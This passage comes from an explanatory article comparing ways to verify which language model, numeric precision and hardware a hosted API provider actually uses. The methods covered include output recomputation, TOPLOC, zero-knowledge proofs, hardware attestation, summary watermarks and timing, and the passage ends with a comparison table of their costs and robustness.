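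The auditor can process the whole answer at once, as in prefill, which often gives three to five times the throughput of generating it token by token. About 300 tokens were enough to separate a 4-bit model from a 16-bit one almost perfectly. Detecting a KV cache stored in 8 bits usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

Differences between chips had little effect on the results for two eight-billion-parameter models, but they hid the smallest deviations for a mixture-of-experts model. Because the method treats such differences as harmless noise, it can support a claim about the model and its precision, but not about whether the provider used H100s.

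To pass this test, a provider has to return the tokens that the claimed model would choose, so making a smaller model write in a similar style isn't enough. Karvonen and colleagues tuned a 4-bit model to defeat a simpler test based only on average likelihood. The simpler test then did little better than chance, but their own test still detected the change.

Customers can already use a version of the method on open models without the provider's help. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the random numbers, and compare the answer with one from their own copy of the model. But a provider could treat these unusual requests differently. If the provider shares the seeds for all its traffic, an auditor can check any answer afterwards, including answers to requests that didn't look like tests.

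TOPLOC, an earlier method, doesn't need a shared seed. The provider sends the answer with a compressed record of the 128 largest values in the model's final hidden layer, and the auditor recomputes those values. This requires a change to the provider's software and shows only that the claimed model processed the text, which another model or a person might have written. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC's standard threshold fails to detect quantisation. Their own version, which stores a random projection of the hidden values, detected 4-bit weights from two tokens on some models.

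A zero-knowledge proof would let customers check a model's calculation without seeing its weights or repeating the work. One system took 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from Llama 2 7B. At that rate, proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days.

### Hardware attestation

With attestation, a processor signs a report on the software it has loaded, using a key that its manufacturer built in. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the owner of the machine shouldn't be able to read or alter. If the report also covers the weights and the accelerator, the customer can check which model and hardware were used without measuring speed or reading the text.

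The provider has to install suitable hardware and let outsiders verify its serving stack. The customer still has to trust the manufacturer and its keys, and has to know that the answer came from the machine that signed the report. A signature on a program means little unless someone has checked what the program does. Every software update changes the report, so the provider has to publish new reference values each time.

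*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method between text tests and attestation. An auditor assigns each model a secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use them slightly more often in its reasoning summaries, the short explanations that some services show beside an answer. The auditor can later check for these words without access to the provider's machines. But if the provider generates the summary separately from the answer, a genuine summary doesn't show which model wrote the answer.

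### How the kinds of evidence compare

The costs below are for a single audit and don't all cover the same work.

| Evidence | Access needed | Claim tested | Cost | Resistance to imitation | Resistance to updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Arrival times and a reference | Speed, or the model or chip if the other is known | About 8 cents for a week of hourly tests, plus the reference | Weak if the substitute is faster | Weak |
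| Likelihood of the text, *API-TAIL* | Text and the claimed model's weights | Model | Up to 16 cents and 8 GPU-minutes | Delays don't help, but a previous release can pass | Good for the configurations it allows for |
| Choice questions, Miao and colleagues | Text and a trusted endpoint | Model together with its settings | 0.3 to 4.8 cents, plus up to 96 cents for the reference | Weak if the provider recognises the questions | Varies by model |
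| Coding tasks, Lu and colleagues | An agent service and a reference for each configuration | Model in an authorised configuration | Six coding sessions, plus the references | Good according to the researchers | Good for listed configurations |
| Rounding errors, Zhang and colleagues | Output scores, the model and candidate chips | Chip, number format and kernels | About 60,000 tokens per candidate | Weak if the provider alters the scores | Mixed |
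| Recomputation, Karvonen and colleagues | Weights, and a shared seed or zero temperature | Model, precision and sampling | Reprocessing hundreds to thousands of tokens | Strong for the answers checked | Good for small numerical changes |
| Attestation | Provider's cooperation and suitable hardware | Chip and software, possibly weights | Mostly set-up by the provider | Strong if the hardware and keys are secure | Needs new reference values |

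An auditor who can read the answers should use their text to check which model produced them. Timing is more useful when the text is unavailable or the claim being checked is about speed.

A network operator who sees only encrypted packets can't use any of the text tests. The operator has only the packet sizes and timing that Pouryousef and colleagues used, and padding can hide the sizes.

Timing is also useful for continuous monitoring, though it saves little money, because a customer could run Miao and colleagues' 4.8-cent audit every day for less than $18 a year. Its main advantage is that it works on the customer's ordinary requests, which the provider can't pick out as tests. A customer could log the arrival times of every answer and run a text audit whenever the timing changes. This would catch accidental faults and careless substitutions, but it could miss a provider that keeps its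 timing steady.

If other evidence establishes the model and its precision, speed can also support a claim about hardware. Without speculative decoding, a provider that serves the 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits at 7.3 milliseconds per token must read at least 9.6 terabytes per second from memory. Two H100 SXMs can't do that, but three can, and so can two H200s. The measurement therefore gives a minimum for total bandwidth but doesn't identify the chips that supply it.

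Some customers pay for speed and don't mind which chip provides it. They can test the provider's claim directly by measuring the speed, which a provider can't fake by adding delays. However, slow answers can't disprove OpenAI's offer of "up to" 750 tokens per second on its Ultrafast tier. Customers could check a promise of at least 500 tokens per second in 95% of answers.
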